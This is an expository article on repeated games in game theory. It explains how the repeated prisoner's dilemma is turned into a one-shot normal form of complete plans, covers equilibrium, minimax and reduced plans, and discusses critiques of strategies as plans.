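# Turning a repeated game into a one-shot game: complete plans, the normal form and its size

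## Repeated games, histories and payoffs

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision over and over, and can base their choices on what happened earlier. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, calls repeated games economists' basic model of long-run relationships, and their applications include collusion among firms, informal insurance and the evolution of reciprocal altruism. Such a game can be described round by round, or as a one-shot game in which each player chooses, before the first round, a complete plan for everything that might happen. The second description matters because the founding theorems of game theory are about games played once.

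### The stage game and its rounds

The building block is the stage game, the one-round game that the players play again and again. It consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same moment. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs that Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, uses (player 1's payoff comes first in each cell):

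| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

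A round is one playing of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, CD denotes a round in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, and CC, DC and DD are read the same way. A history is the finite list of what all players did up to some point, such as (CC, CD) after two rounds. The only history before round one is the empty history. After t rounds, the prisoner's dilemma has 4^t possible histories. A play is the full sequence of actions from the first round to the last, or an infinite sequence if there is no last round. Players can use the history so far to choose their next action, and payoffs are assigned to whole plays.

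The payoff table is the same in every round, and no action changes what is possible later. Only the players' knowledge of past play links the rounds, so exactly what they know matters a good deal.

### What the players know, and when

The simplest assumption is perfect monitoring, which means that before each round every player knows all actions taken in earlier rounds. Monitoring is often weaker in real relationships, and Wolitzky gives two examples. Firms that choose how much to produce may then see only the common market price, which also depends on random demand, so they all receive the same noisy signal (public monitoring). Firms that set prices may then see only their own sales, so each receives its own noisy signal (private monitoring). Everything below assumes perfect monitoring.

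Perfect monitoring differs from perfect information, though the two are easy to confuse. In chess, which has perfect information, a player about to move knows every move made so far, and nobody else moves at the same time. A player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma knows every earlier round but has to act without knowing what the other player is doing in this one. The literature uses "perfect information" loosely. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in the chapter *Repeated Games* of *A Course in Game Theory*, describe the repeated game as one with "perfect information (and simultaneous moves)", and Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, omits the parenthesis and refers to repeated games with perfect information. Both mean only that players observe past actions.

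A tree makes the difference visible. The extensive form of a game is such a tree of moves, together with a record of what each player knows at each move. Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Repeated Games*, draw the prisoner's dilemma played twice in this way, with other payoffs but the same shape. At the root player 1 chooses C or D. Two branches lead to two points at which player 2 chooses. Since player 2 must choose without knowing which branch player 1 took, we tie the two points together into one information set: a set of points in the tree that the player about to move cannot tell apart. A player has to take the same action at every point of an information set, for the plain reason that the player does not know at which of them the game stands. (Putting player 1 at the root is a convention of drawing. Player 2 could go there just as well, with player 1's points tied together instead.)

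Round one ends at four points, one for each of CC, CD, DC and DD. Both players then learn which outcome occurred, so each point is a separate information set for player 1, whose move is again drawn first. Player 2 has eight points, grouped into four information sets of two points each, whereas in chess every information set would contain a single point. Player 2 knows which pair the game has reached, because each pair follows a different first round, but doesn't know player 1's current action. Each player has five information sets in total, one for the empty history and one for each possible first round.

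The tree has sixteen endpoints, one for each play. With payoffs averaged over the two rounds they are:

| First round | then CC | then CD | then DC | then DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **CD** | 1.5, 3.5 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **DC** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| **DD** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The tree also relies on the assumption of perfect recall, which means that no player ever forgets what they knew or did earlier. If player 1 could not remember in round two whether they had cooperated in round one, they would have larger information sets, one containing CC and DC and the other containing CD and DD. Harold Kuhn, who introduced the notion in 1953, wrote that the rules allow each player to "remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices". In *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, Battigalli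 and Generoso (2021) reasonably object to this wording because memory is a trait of the person, which no rule of a game can take away. Their example is a friendly chess match in which nobody writes down the moves. The players see each move as it happens, but whether they can later reconstruct the tenth depends on their own memory. In a tournament with a public log, they could look it up. In a repeated game, perfect monitoring gives players information about past actions, and perfect recall is the further assumption that they remember it.

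### From a stream of payoffs to one number

A play gives each player a stream of payoffs, where g(t) is the player's payoff in round t. To compare plays, a player needs a single number for each stream. Three rules for calculating it are in common use.

If the game has a known last round T, the usual choice is the average over the T rounds:

(g(1) + g(2) + … + g(T)) / T

Dividing the total payoff by the number of rounds, T, keeps it on the scale of the stage game, so payoffs from a ten-round game and a thousand-round game are comparable. The undivided total would rank the plays in the same way.

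If there is no last round, the plain sum will usually be infinite. One remedy is the discounted sum, which gives later rounds less weight. Fix a discount factor d between 0 and 1 and give round t the weight (1−d)d^(t−1):

(1−d) × (g(1) + d·g(2) + d^2·g(3) + …)

The weights add up to 1, so a constant stream of 3 is worth 3. A player with d near 1 is patient, while one with d near 0 cares about little beyond the current round. Leyton-Brown and Wright point out that d can also be interpreted as the probability that the game continues after each round, with players who are not impatient at all. With d = 0.9, the game then lasts ten rounds on average. The analysis is the same under both interpretations.

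The other remedy is the long-run average, the limit of the T-round averages as T grows without bound:

lim (g(1) + g(2) + … + g(T)) / T as T → ∞

Under this rule, no finite stretch of rounds affects how a player ranks streams of payoffs. Osborne and Rubinstein note that the player prefers a stream of zeros followed by 2 forever to a constant stream of 1s, no matter how many zeros come first. They concede that this looks strange, but give nationalist struggles as an example of people valuing the long run that far above the short run.

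Take player 1's payoff from three plays of the prisoner's dilemma:

| Play | Average over T rounds | Discounted | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC in every round | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DC once, then CC | 3 + 1/T | 4 − d | 3 |
| DC once, then DD | 1 + 3/T | 4 − 3d | 1 |

Getting away with a single defection is worth something under the first two rules and nothing under the long-run average.

The long-run average may also fail to exist, because the averages may have no limit. Suppose both players cooperate in round 1, defect for the next 9 rounds, cooperate for the next 90, defect for the next 900, and so on. The average payoff is 1.2 after ten rounds, 2.82 after a hundred, about 1.18 after a thousand and about 2.82 again after ten thousand, and it does not converge. Sorin lists the usual fixes, such as taking the lower or the upper limit of the averages, and different fixes can give different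 games. Long-run averages also lack a continuity property that existence proofs depend on.

Whether to assume a last round is partly a matter of judgement, and Osborne and Rubinstein disagree about it in their textbook. Rubinstein argues that the choice should depend on whether the players take the final round into account. He thinks the infinite game better describes people who play a prisoner's dilemma twenty times in a laboratory, because they ignore the end until it is close. Osborne replies that the infinite game is consistent with so many kinds of behaviour that its agreement with the data is little evidence for it. This report uses both models.

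### Equilibrium and value

In a game played once, a best reply is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff possible against the others' given choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best reply to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma played once, DD is the only equilibrium.

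Some games have no equilibrium unless players can randomise. In matching pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would have done better by showing the other side. In a one-shot game, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and the payoff is then an expected payoff. If both players show heads with probability one half, neither can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. By contrast, a finite game with perfect information, such as chess, always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

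Matching pennies is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Let g(x, y) be player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses the mixed strategy x and player 2 uses y. Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of max over x of min over y of g(x, y) by choosing the x whose worst case is best. Player 2 can hold player 1's expected payoff to at most min over y of max over x of g(x, y). If these two amounts are equal, they are the value of the game, also called the minimax value. The value of matching pennies is 0.

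Outside zero-sum games, the corresponding quantity is a player's minimax level, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible. It is 1 for each player in the prisoner's dilemma, because the worst the opponent can do is defect. Sorin and Wolitzky let the other players randomise when holding a player's payoff down, but Osborne and Rubinstein do not. Without randomisation, player 1's level in matching pennies rises from 0 to 1, because player 1 has a winning reply to whichever side player 2 shows.

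Two theorems about finite one-shot games do most of the work in what follows.

**Nash's theorem.** Every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash proved this in about a page in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) and gave a second, more elementary proof in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

By the **minimax theorem**, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value in mixed strategies, meaning that the highest expected payoff player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest to which player 2 can hold player 1. Von Neumann proved this in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928).

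Nash observed in the 1950 note that, for two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the minimax theorem, and all equilibria give the same payoffs. In other games, two equilibria may give quite different payoffs.

The definitions of best reply and equilibrium apply to a repeated game with complete plans in place of single actions. Suppose each player plans to cooperate until somebody defects and to defect from then on. Under discounting, a player who follows this plan gets 3, while one who defects in round one gets at most 4 − 3d, as in the last line of the table above. The two plans are therefore an equilibrium whenever d is at least 1/3, and the players cooperate in every round. They cannot sustain this cooperation in equilibrium when the last round is known. Sorin shows that the only equilibrium payoff of the T-round prisoner's dilemma is (1, 1), however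 large T is.

Game theorists often require subgame perfect equilibrium, which is stronger than Nash equilibrium. The plans must be an equilibrium after every history, including histories that never occur if the players follow the plans. In the two-round game, suppose player 2 always defects, and player 1 cooperates in round two after CC but otherwise defects. Both defect twice and neither can gain by changing plans, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame perfect, because after CC player 1 would gain a unit by defecting instead.

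Nash's theorem and the minimax theorem both concern a game in which each player chooses once, from a finite list, having seen nothing beforehand. Both can be applied to the stage game, and the results carry over to the repeated game. Leyton-Brown and Wright note that players who repeat a stage-game equilibrium in every round, ignoring the past, are also in equilibrium in the repeated game. Sorin calls the zero-sum case trivial, since each player can draw afresh from the same optimal mixed strategy in every round and the value is unchanged. But this approach never produces the cooperation in the example with d ≥ 1/3, which is not an equilibrium of any single round and exists only because the players respond to history. How can theorems about games played once apply to a game played many times?

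## How a repeated game becomes a one-shot choice of plans

We can turn a repeated game into a one-shot game by changing what counts as an action. In the one-shot version, each action is a complete plan for the repeated game, and the players' chosen plans together determine everything that happens.

### From plans to payoffs

Write A_i for the actions that player i has in the stage game, and H for the set of all histories after which there is still a round to play, including the empty history ∅. A plan (or pure strategy) for player i is a function

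s_i : H → A_i

that assigns one action to every history. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, defines the strategies of a repeated game in this way. A familiar example is tit-for-tat: cooperate in round one, and afterwards do whatever the other player did in the round before.

In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, H has five members, so we can write a plan as five letters. With the histories in the order ∅, CC, CD, DC, DD, tit-for-tat for player 1 is C, C, D, C, D. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, write plans for any finite game the same way. They number a player's information sets from 1 to q and number the branches at each one, so a plan is a list of q numbers.

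The conversion has three steps.

1. List all the plans of each player.
2. Take one plan from each player and work out the play that results. Applying the plans to the empty history gives the actions of round one. Those actions form a history, and applying the plans to it gives round two, and so on. In symbols, if s(h) is the combination of actions that the plans assign to the history h, then a(1) = s(∅) and a(t) = s(a(1), …, a(t−1)).
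3. Calculate each player's payoff from that play, by whichever rule the game uses, and enter it as the payoff for this combination of plans. Do the same for every other combination.

The result is the normal form of the repeated game, in which each player chooses a single plan without knowing what the others have chosen.

Suppose player 1 uses tit-for-tat in the two-round game and player 2 uses the plan "cooperate, then defect whatever happened". Both plans assign C to the empty history, so round one is CC. After CC, tit-for-tat assigns C and player 2's plan assigns D, so round two is CD. The play is (CC, CD), and the total payoffs are 3 + 0 = 3 for player 1 and 3 + 4 = 7 for player 2.

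The procedure also works when there is no last round. It never finishes, but it reaches any given round after finitely many steps, so the plans still determine a unique play. But the list of plans is then infinite, and if payoffs are long-run averages, some plays have no payoff to enter in the normal form.

In games with chance moves, such as the shuffling of a deck, a combination of plans produces a probability distribution over plays, and the entry is each player's expected payoff. Luce and Raiffa work through an example with three sets of cards numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player holds one set, and the third is shuffled into a deck. The players turn over the deck's cards one at a time and bid for each by simultaneously playing a card from their hands. The higher bidder takes the card, and the player with the larger total wins the game. Player 1 always bids 2 for the 1, 3 for the 2 and 1 for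 the 3. Player 2 bids the value of the first card, and then plays the larger of the two remaining cards in hand if player 1 opened with a 3 and the smaller otherwise. Over the six possible orders of the deck, player 1 wins once, draws three times and loses twice. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the entry for player 1 is −1/6.

Luce and Raiffa point out that when a game has chance moves, a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to fill in the table. Numerical payoffs are then needed even if players don't randomise, contrary to what people sometimes suppose. The repeated prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring has no chance moves, but a repeated game between firms that see only a noisy market price has them.

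A guessing game in Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, gives an idea of what the conversion is good for. Player 1 picks one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Player 2 guesses until correct, hears "high" or "low" after each wrong guess, and pays player 1 one unit per guess. Raghavan calls the plans "master plans" and leaves out the obviously bad ones. These are the payments to player 1:

| Card picked | Guess 1, 2, 3 | Guess 1, 3, 2 | Guess 2, then the right card | Guess 3, 1, 2 | Guess 3, 2, 1 |
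|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The original game can last three turns, and player 2 learns something after each. In the table each player chooses only once, so the minimax theorem applies and the game has a value, which Raghavan gives as 9/5. Player 1 guarantees an expected payment of at least 9/5 by picking the cards with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Player 2 keeps the expected payment from exceeding 9/5 by opening with 2 with probability 3/5 and playing "1, 3, 2" and "3, 1, 2" with probability 1/5 each.

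### Von Neumann's argument

Von Neumann presented his work on games in Göttingen in December 1926 and published it in the 1928 paper that contains the minimax theorem. *Lectures on the Theory of Games* (Kuhn, 2003) calls that paper the theory's "birth announcement", if not its birth. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reports that von Neumann counted as games not only roulette, chess and bridge but any event, when considered for its effects on the participants.

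To cover so much, he described a game as a list of events. Some depend on chance, with known probabilities, and the rest depend on a player's free choice. For each free choice, the description specifies who makes it and which earlier results that player knows. It also includes a payoff function for each player, and the payoffs must sum to zero. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this last condition, but the conversion doesn't need it. The two-round prisoner's dilemma has no chance events and four free choices, two by each player.

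Von Neumann then simplified the game by defining a strategy as a complete plan that contains the player's decision for every conceivable situation. If each player chooses a strategy at the start, each makes only one choice, however many the original game required. The players choose before any chance event has occurred, so he could combine all the chance events into a single lottery, and then remove the lottery by replacing actual payoffs with expected ones. In the resulting game, each player picks the number of a strategy without any information about the numbers the others pick.

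This reduction holds for any number of players. In 1928 von Neumann had no existence result for the general case, so the theorem he proved with the reduction covers only games between two players.

Von Neumann also had a rival for priority, the French mathematician Émile Borel, who had published on games in the early 1920s. Nakayama, in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*, credits Borel with mixed strategies, though not with the minimax theorem. Von Neumann wrote that he heard of Borel's notes only when his own paper was already in proof. Kjeldsen finds this credible, since von Neumann waited until May 1928, long after he had submitted the paper, to have an announcement presented to the Paris academy. In 1953 Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was the true founder of game theory. His dispute with von Neumann was mostly about how much the minimax theorem mattered, and had little to do with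 the reduction to plans.

According to Kjeldsen, von Neumann wanted the game concept as simple as possible without any loss of generality. It is not obvious that he got this. Deciding everything beforehand looks like a handicap, because someone who waits can learn from what happens. The claim that it is no handicap relies on several premises:

1. The players know the rules, so they can list in advance every situation in which they might have to act. Luce and Raiffa call full knowledge of the game a serious idealisation that real situations rarely satisfy. They consider it less serious once the game is in normal form, which is hard to accept for a repeated game, because players can construct the table only from the rules. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, at least, there isn't much to know.
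2. A choice can depend only on what the player knows when making it. People who decide on the spot therefore follow some function from histories to actions, even if they never write it down, and that function is a plan. (If they toss a coin on the spot, the matter is less simple.)
3. A plan can respond to anything the player will learn. By waiting, the player finds out which history has occurred, but the plan already contains an action for that history, and for all the others too.
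4. The players do not know one another's plans. What the rules let them discover about the others' behaviour appears in the histories, and so in the plan. Seeing another player's whole plan would be extra information, which the original game doesn't provide. For the same reason, "simultaneously" need not be taken literally. One player could write a plan on Monday and the other on Tuesday, provided that neither sees what the other wrote.
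5. Payoffs depend only on the play. Luce and Raiffa note that this leaves room for altruism and spite, because a player's payoff may reflect what happens to the others. It excludes a player who minds being tied to a plan even when the play is the same.
6. The players later do what their plans prescribe. Either something binds them to their plans, or they foresee correctly what they will choose.

If all of these hold, any way of playing round by round corresponds to a plan with the same payoffs, so the players lose nothing by choosing in advance.

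I would put most of the weight on the last premise, since the others largely spell out what a game and a plan are.

Luce and Raiffa, whose book follows the outline of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, use an umpire to reduce a game to a single choice of plans. The players hand in their plans, and the umpire plays the game out without consulting them again. Luce and Raiffa admit that for many games nobody could write a plan clearly enough for an umpire to use, so this is possible only in principle.

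Having an umpire carry out your plan is different from correctly predicting your own moves. Suppose player 1 hands in tit-for-tat for the two-round game and both players cooperate in round one. The umpire then cooperates for player 1 in round two, although player 1 would gain a unit by defecting. Players who were only predicting their own behaviour would never predict this. In equilibrium the difference mostly disappears, because a player whose plan cooperated in round two after a history that actually occurs would do better with another plan. The difference remains for histories that do not occur, unless we require subgame perfect equilibrium.

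The game tree became standard only later. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described their 1944 book as the completion of the 1928 theory, after further work in 1940 and 1941. Luce and Raiffa adopted the description of the extensive form that Kuhn published in 1953, which they found more compact than the one in the 1944 book. Around the same time, J. C. C. McKinsey and several others studied when two different trees represent the same game. Even the simple card game above has several trees, because we can draw either player's bid first and can treat the shuffle as one chance move or two. All of these trees have the same normal form.

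Luce and Raiffa reduce every finite game to a single choice per player, then ask, "What sleight of hand is this?" They answer that we have exchanged a complicated game tree for "the numerical tedium of listing all available strategies". For two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the list is still manageable.

### The two-round prisoner's dilemma as a table

A full plan for this game consists of a first action and a reply to each of the four possible first rounds, which makes 32 plans. Eight are enough for the table because a player's first action rules out two of the four first rounds, so the replies to those two are never used. Each label below gives the first action, then the reply if the other player cooperated, then the reply if the other player defected. Tit-for-tat is C-CD, and "cooperate, then defect" is C-DD. The entries are total payoffs over both rounds, with player 1 choosing the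 row.

| | C-CC | C-CD | C-DC | C-DD | D-CC | D-CD | D-DC | D-DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C-CC** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 0, 8 | 0, 8 |
| **C-CD** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| **C-DC** | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 0, 8 | 0, 8 |
| **C-DD** | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| **D-CC** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 | 7, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
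| **D-CD** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 | 7, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 1 | 2, 2 | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **D-DC** | 8, 0 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 | 5, 1 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **D-DD** | 8, 0 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 2, 2 | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two players who both use tit-for-tat cooperate twice and get 6 each. Tit-for-tat against C-DD gives 3 and 7, as in the calculation above.

In the stage game, defecting is best whatever the other player does, but no plan in this table is best against all eight plans, so the table is not a larger prisoner's dilemma. Always defecting (D-DD) is a best reply to six of them. The exceptions are C-CD and D-CD, the two plans that answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Against tit-for-tat (C-CD), a player who always defects gets 5, while one who cooperates first and then defects gets 7. Cooperating first and then defecting is also better against D-CD, even though the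 other player is certain to defect in round one. The player gets 0 in that round and 4 in the next, whereas always defecting gives only 2 in total.

Even so, cooperation does not survive in equilibrium. Tit-for-tat is not a best reply to itself, since C-DD gets 7 against it instead of 6. Checking the other cells in the same way leaves only the bottom right-hand one, where both players always defect. (In the table of all 32 plans this cell becomes sixteen, because each player has four plans that behave like D-DD. They include the plan that would cooperate after CC, from the earlier example of an equilibrium that is not subgame perfect.)

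The players also cannot do better by choosing their plans at random. If a player's plan cooperates in round two after a first-round outcome that occurs with positive probability, the player could switch to a plan that defects there and is otherwise identical. The other player has no third round in which to respond, so the switch gains one unit whenever that outcome occurs. In any equilibrium, with or without randomization, both players therefore defect in round two with certainty and get 1 each from it.

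Now suppose one of them sometimes opens with cooperation. By always defecting instead, that player would gain one unit in round one and still get at least 1 in round two, whatever the other player did in response. So neither player opens with cooperation in any equilibrium. Both defect in both rounds, and each gets a total of 2.

Repeating this argument backwards from any known last round, one round at a time, gives defection in every round. It works because a player who always defects gets at least 1 in each round, and 1 is also the equilibrium payoff. In some other stage games, the players can force one player's payoff below the equilibrium level, and the threat of doing so later can sustain different behaviour in the early rounds.

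People in laboratories do not behave like this. In the early 1950s Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two people play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the results did not seem to support the equilibrium. Nakayama reports that Nash commented that the repeated game is different from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and that ordinary people would find it hard to reason back from the hundredth round. He thought that a plan of cooperating until the other player defects would describe their behaviour better. For a more interesting experiment, he suggested matching players at random in each round and not telling them what their opponents had done, so that they could not base a plan on their opponents' past actions.

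## Why a plan covers situations the plan itself rules out

In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, the full plan for tit-for-tat is C, C, D, C, D. The last two letters are for the histories DC and DD, which player 1 cannot reach by following the plan, because tit-for-tat opens with cooperation. The plan still includes them because, by definition, it must specify an action for every history.

This is odd if a plan is what a person intends to do. Someone who intends to take the train doesn't normally also decide where to park the car. The extra letters don't affect payoffs either, so the table of the two-round game leaves them out.

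### Plans that always lead to the same play

Two plans of a player are equivalent if they produce the same play against every choice of plans by the other players. *Sequential Games* (2026), part of a textbook from Bocconi University, proves that two plans are equivalent exactly when they rule out the same histories and prescribe the same action after every history they do not rule out.

To prove this, suppose two plans of player 1 lead to different plays against some plan of player 2, and take the last history that the two plays share. Player 2 does the same thing after that history, so the plays can diverge only because player 1's plans prescribe different actions after a history that both allow. Conversely, if the plans prescribe different actions after a history that both allow, some plan of player 2 leads to that history, and the plays against that plan differ. If only one of player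 1's plans allows some history, player 2 can again choose a plan that leads to it, and only one of the plays reaches it.

A reduced plan is a class of equivalent plans. In a repeated game, as Neyman notes, it amounts to a function

r_i : finite sequences of the others' past actions → A_i

A plan can be reduced to a function of the other players' past actions, because anyone who knows the plan can work out the player's own past actions from theirs. Suppose player 1 uses tit-for-tat and player 2 has played C, D, C. Player 1 must have opened with C, then copied C, then copied D, so the history is (CC, CD, DC). Tit-for-tat rules out every other history with the same actions by player 2. Two different functions of this kind cannot be equivalent. Whatever the player does, the others can play a shortest sequence of actions to which the two functions respond differently, and the resulting plays then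 differ.

In the two-round game, the reduced plans are therefore the three-letter labels of the table, such as C-CD for tit-for-tat. Each letter has two possible actions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 reduced plans, against 2^5 = 32 full ones. Counting the members of each class of equivalent plans gives the same number. The size of a plan's class is the product of the numbers of actions available after the histories the plan rules out. Every plan here rules out two histories, with two actions available after each, so each class has four members, and 32/4 = 8. Tit-for-tat's class is CCDCC, CCDCD, CCDDC and CCDDD. The reduction grows rapidly with the number of rounds.

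Many authors merge a player's plans whenever they give all players the same payoffs, even if the plans lead to different play. This makes no difference in the two-round prisoner's dilemma, since no two rows or columns of the eight-by-eight table are identical. But in a game whose payoffs are all zero, this rule merges all of a player's plans into one.

### What reduced plans leave out

Reduced plans are enough for the payoff table and for Nash equilibrium. Replacing a plan with an equivalent one changes nobody's payoff, so it cannot create or destroy an equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, remark that if Nash equilibrium were the only solution of interest, we could define a strategy without the extra instructions. The sixteen equilibrium cells in the table of all 32 plans all represent the same equilibrium in reduced plans.

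Only one of the sixteen is subgame perfect, the one in which both players defect after every history. Reduced plans cannot single it out because they don't specify what players do after departing from their own plans.

The loss is easier to see in the game without a last round. Compare the plan that sustained cooperation there, here called *Anyone*, with a close variant:

- *Anyone*: cooperate until anyone has defected, then defect for ever.
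- *Opponent*: cooperate until the other player has defected, then defect for ever.

*Anyone* and *Opponent* are equivalent because a player who follows either plan never defects first. Two players who both use *Opponent* are therefore in Nash equilibrium whenever two who both use *Anyone* are, which is when d is at least 1/3. Now suppose that player 1 defects in round one anyway. Under *Anyone*, both players defect from then on, and neither can gain by doing anything else. Under *Opponent*, player 1 cooperates in round two, since player 2 has not defected, while player 2 defects. Player 1 gets 0 in that round and 1 in each later one, but could have got 1 in round two by defecting. So two players who use *Anyone* are in a subgame perfect equilibrium when d is at least 1/3, and two who use *Opponent* are not, although the reduced plans are the same.

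Reduced plans also contain less information about the tree than full plans do. *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, considers a game in which player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can stop or continue, and then player 1 chooses between two endings. Player 1 has four full plans, but the two that stop at once are equivalent, so the reduced table has three rows, two columns and four different plays. No game tree has this as its full table. Two real decisions would give a player at least four plans, so each player could have only one, and the tree would contain just two moves. If player 1 moved first, two of player 1's three actions would have to end the game at once to leave only four plays, but the table has only one row in which player 2's choice makes no difference. If player 2 moved first, one column would have to contain a single play throughout,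 and neither does. To rebuild the original tree, we would need to know which plans were merged.

### Rubinstein's critique

If both players use *Anyone*, player 1 does not defect because player 2 would respond by defecting for ever. Whether player 2 would want to do this depends on what player 2 expects player 1 to do. If player 1 is going to keep defecting, player 2 should defect too, and get 1 per round instead of 0. But if player 1 would return to cooperation and defect again only after player 2 defects, player 2 could get 3 per round by cooperating. When d is at least 1/3, this is at least as good as defecting, which gives 4 − 3d.

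So player 1 cooperates because of a threat, and the threat makes sense only given what player 1 would do after defecting first. But player 1 intends never to defect first, so player 1 has no obvious reason to plan what to do afterwards.

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that theorists describe a strategy as a plan of action but do not use it as one, which often leads to confusion. He holds that an equilibrium strategy describes both the player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. He makes this argument for games in which players move more than once, for mixed strategies, and for games with limited memory.

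In *A Course in Game Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) extend the idea to games with several moves by interpreting the entries for excluded histories as the other players' beliefs about what the player would do after abandoning the plan. In *Anyone*, the entry "defect after DC" in player 1's plan is then player 2's belief about what player 1 would do after DC. As long as player 1 follows the plan, player 2's beliefs match player 1's intentions. After a departure, player 1 has no intention on which player 2 could base a belief, so the strategy has to specify that belief.

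If this is right, it is misleading to say that players choose their strategies, because nobody chooses what other people believe. The conversion to a one-shot game, in which each player picks a plan from a list, still works with reduced plans, which contain only things that a player could intend. But this would be a problem for subgame perfect equilibrium, which also needs the parts that reduced plans leave out.

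In a game with three players, players 2 and 3 must agree about what player 1 would do after an unexpected defection, because player 1's strategy has only one entry for that history. The rules of the game don't guarantee such agreement. A theorist who allows only simple strategies also restricts what players may believe about one another, perhaps without meaning to.

Osborne and Rubinstein use a small game to show how demanding these beliefs can be. Player 1 can end the game at once, with payoffs (2, 1), or let player 2 move. Player 2 can end it with (0, 1) or hand the move back, and player 1 then chooses between (0, 0) and (1, 2). By backward induction, player 1 would choose (1, 2) at the end, so player 2 should hand the move back. But player 2 gets to move only if player 1 has given up a guaranteed payoff of 2 for at most 1. Player 2 must conclude that player 1 is irrational, sees a different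 game, or has made a mistake. If player 1 is irrational, handing the move back could well end in (0, 0). Subgame perfect equilibrium nevertheless requires player 2 to keep assuming that player 1 is rational and understands the game.

### Mistakes, machines and a player's own beliefs

Perhaps players need the extra instructions because they sometimes slip. Suppose player 1 in the two-round prisoner's dilemma means to cooperate and then defect, but accidentally defects in round one once in a hundred games. A version of the plan in which player 1 cooperates after a slip then yields one unit less in round two than a version in which player 1 defects, or 0.01 units less per game on average. The two versions are no longer equivalent, and subgame perfection selects the better one.

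Allowing for mistakes gives the player a use for these instructions, but it adds something to the game, since its rules contain no mistakes, as Osborne and Rubinstein point out. It is also hard to believe when the same "mistake" keeps happening. In their chain-store game, a chain with branches in many cities meets one potential competitor after another. In each city it gets 5 if the competitor stays out, 2 if it tolerates the competitor's entry and 0 if it fights. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, it tolerates everyone who enters. A competitor who has watched it fight ten entrants would have to attribute this to ten mistakes and still expect no fight. If mistakes are independent and each has a probability of one in a hundred, the probability of ten is 10^−20. Osborne and Rubinstein find it more reasonable to expect another fight.

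The idea that a player hands the plan to a machine, or to Luce and Raiffa's umpire, explains the extra instructions less well, because a reliable machine with the program CCDCD will never use the last two letters. In *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games*, Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet (2012) add that if players could bind themselves to a strategy in advance, doing so would be a move in a larger game, and the tree should include it.

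Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, sees little problem with what he calls "superfluous instructions". He contrasts game theory's strategies with the plans that the philosopher Michael Bratman describes, which people leave incomplete because they cannot settle every detail in advance. Roy considers this difference unimportant for ideal agents, who can compute and store all the details without effort. He is right about what the agent will do, but he overlooks what others expect the agent to do. In the comparison of *Anyone* with *Opponent*, the supposedly superfluous instruction determines whether the threat makes sense.

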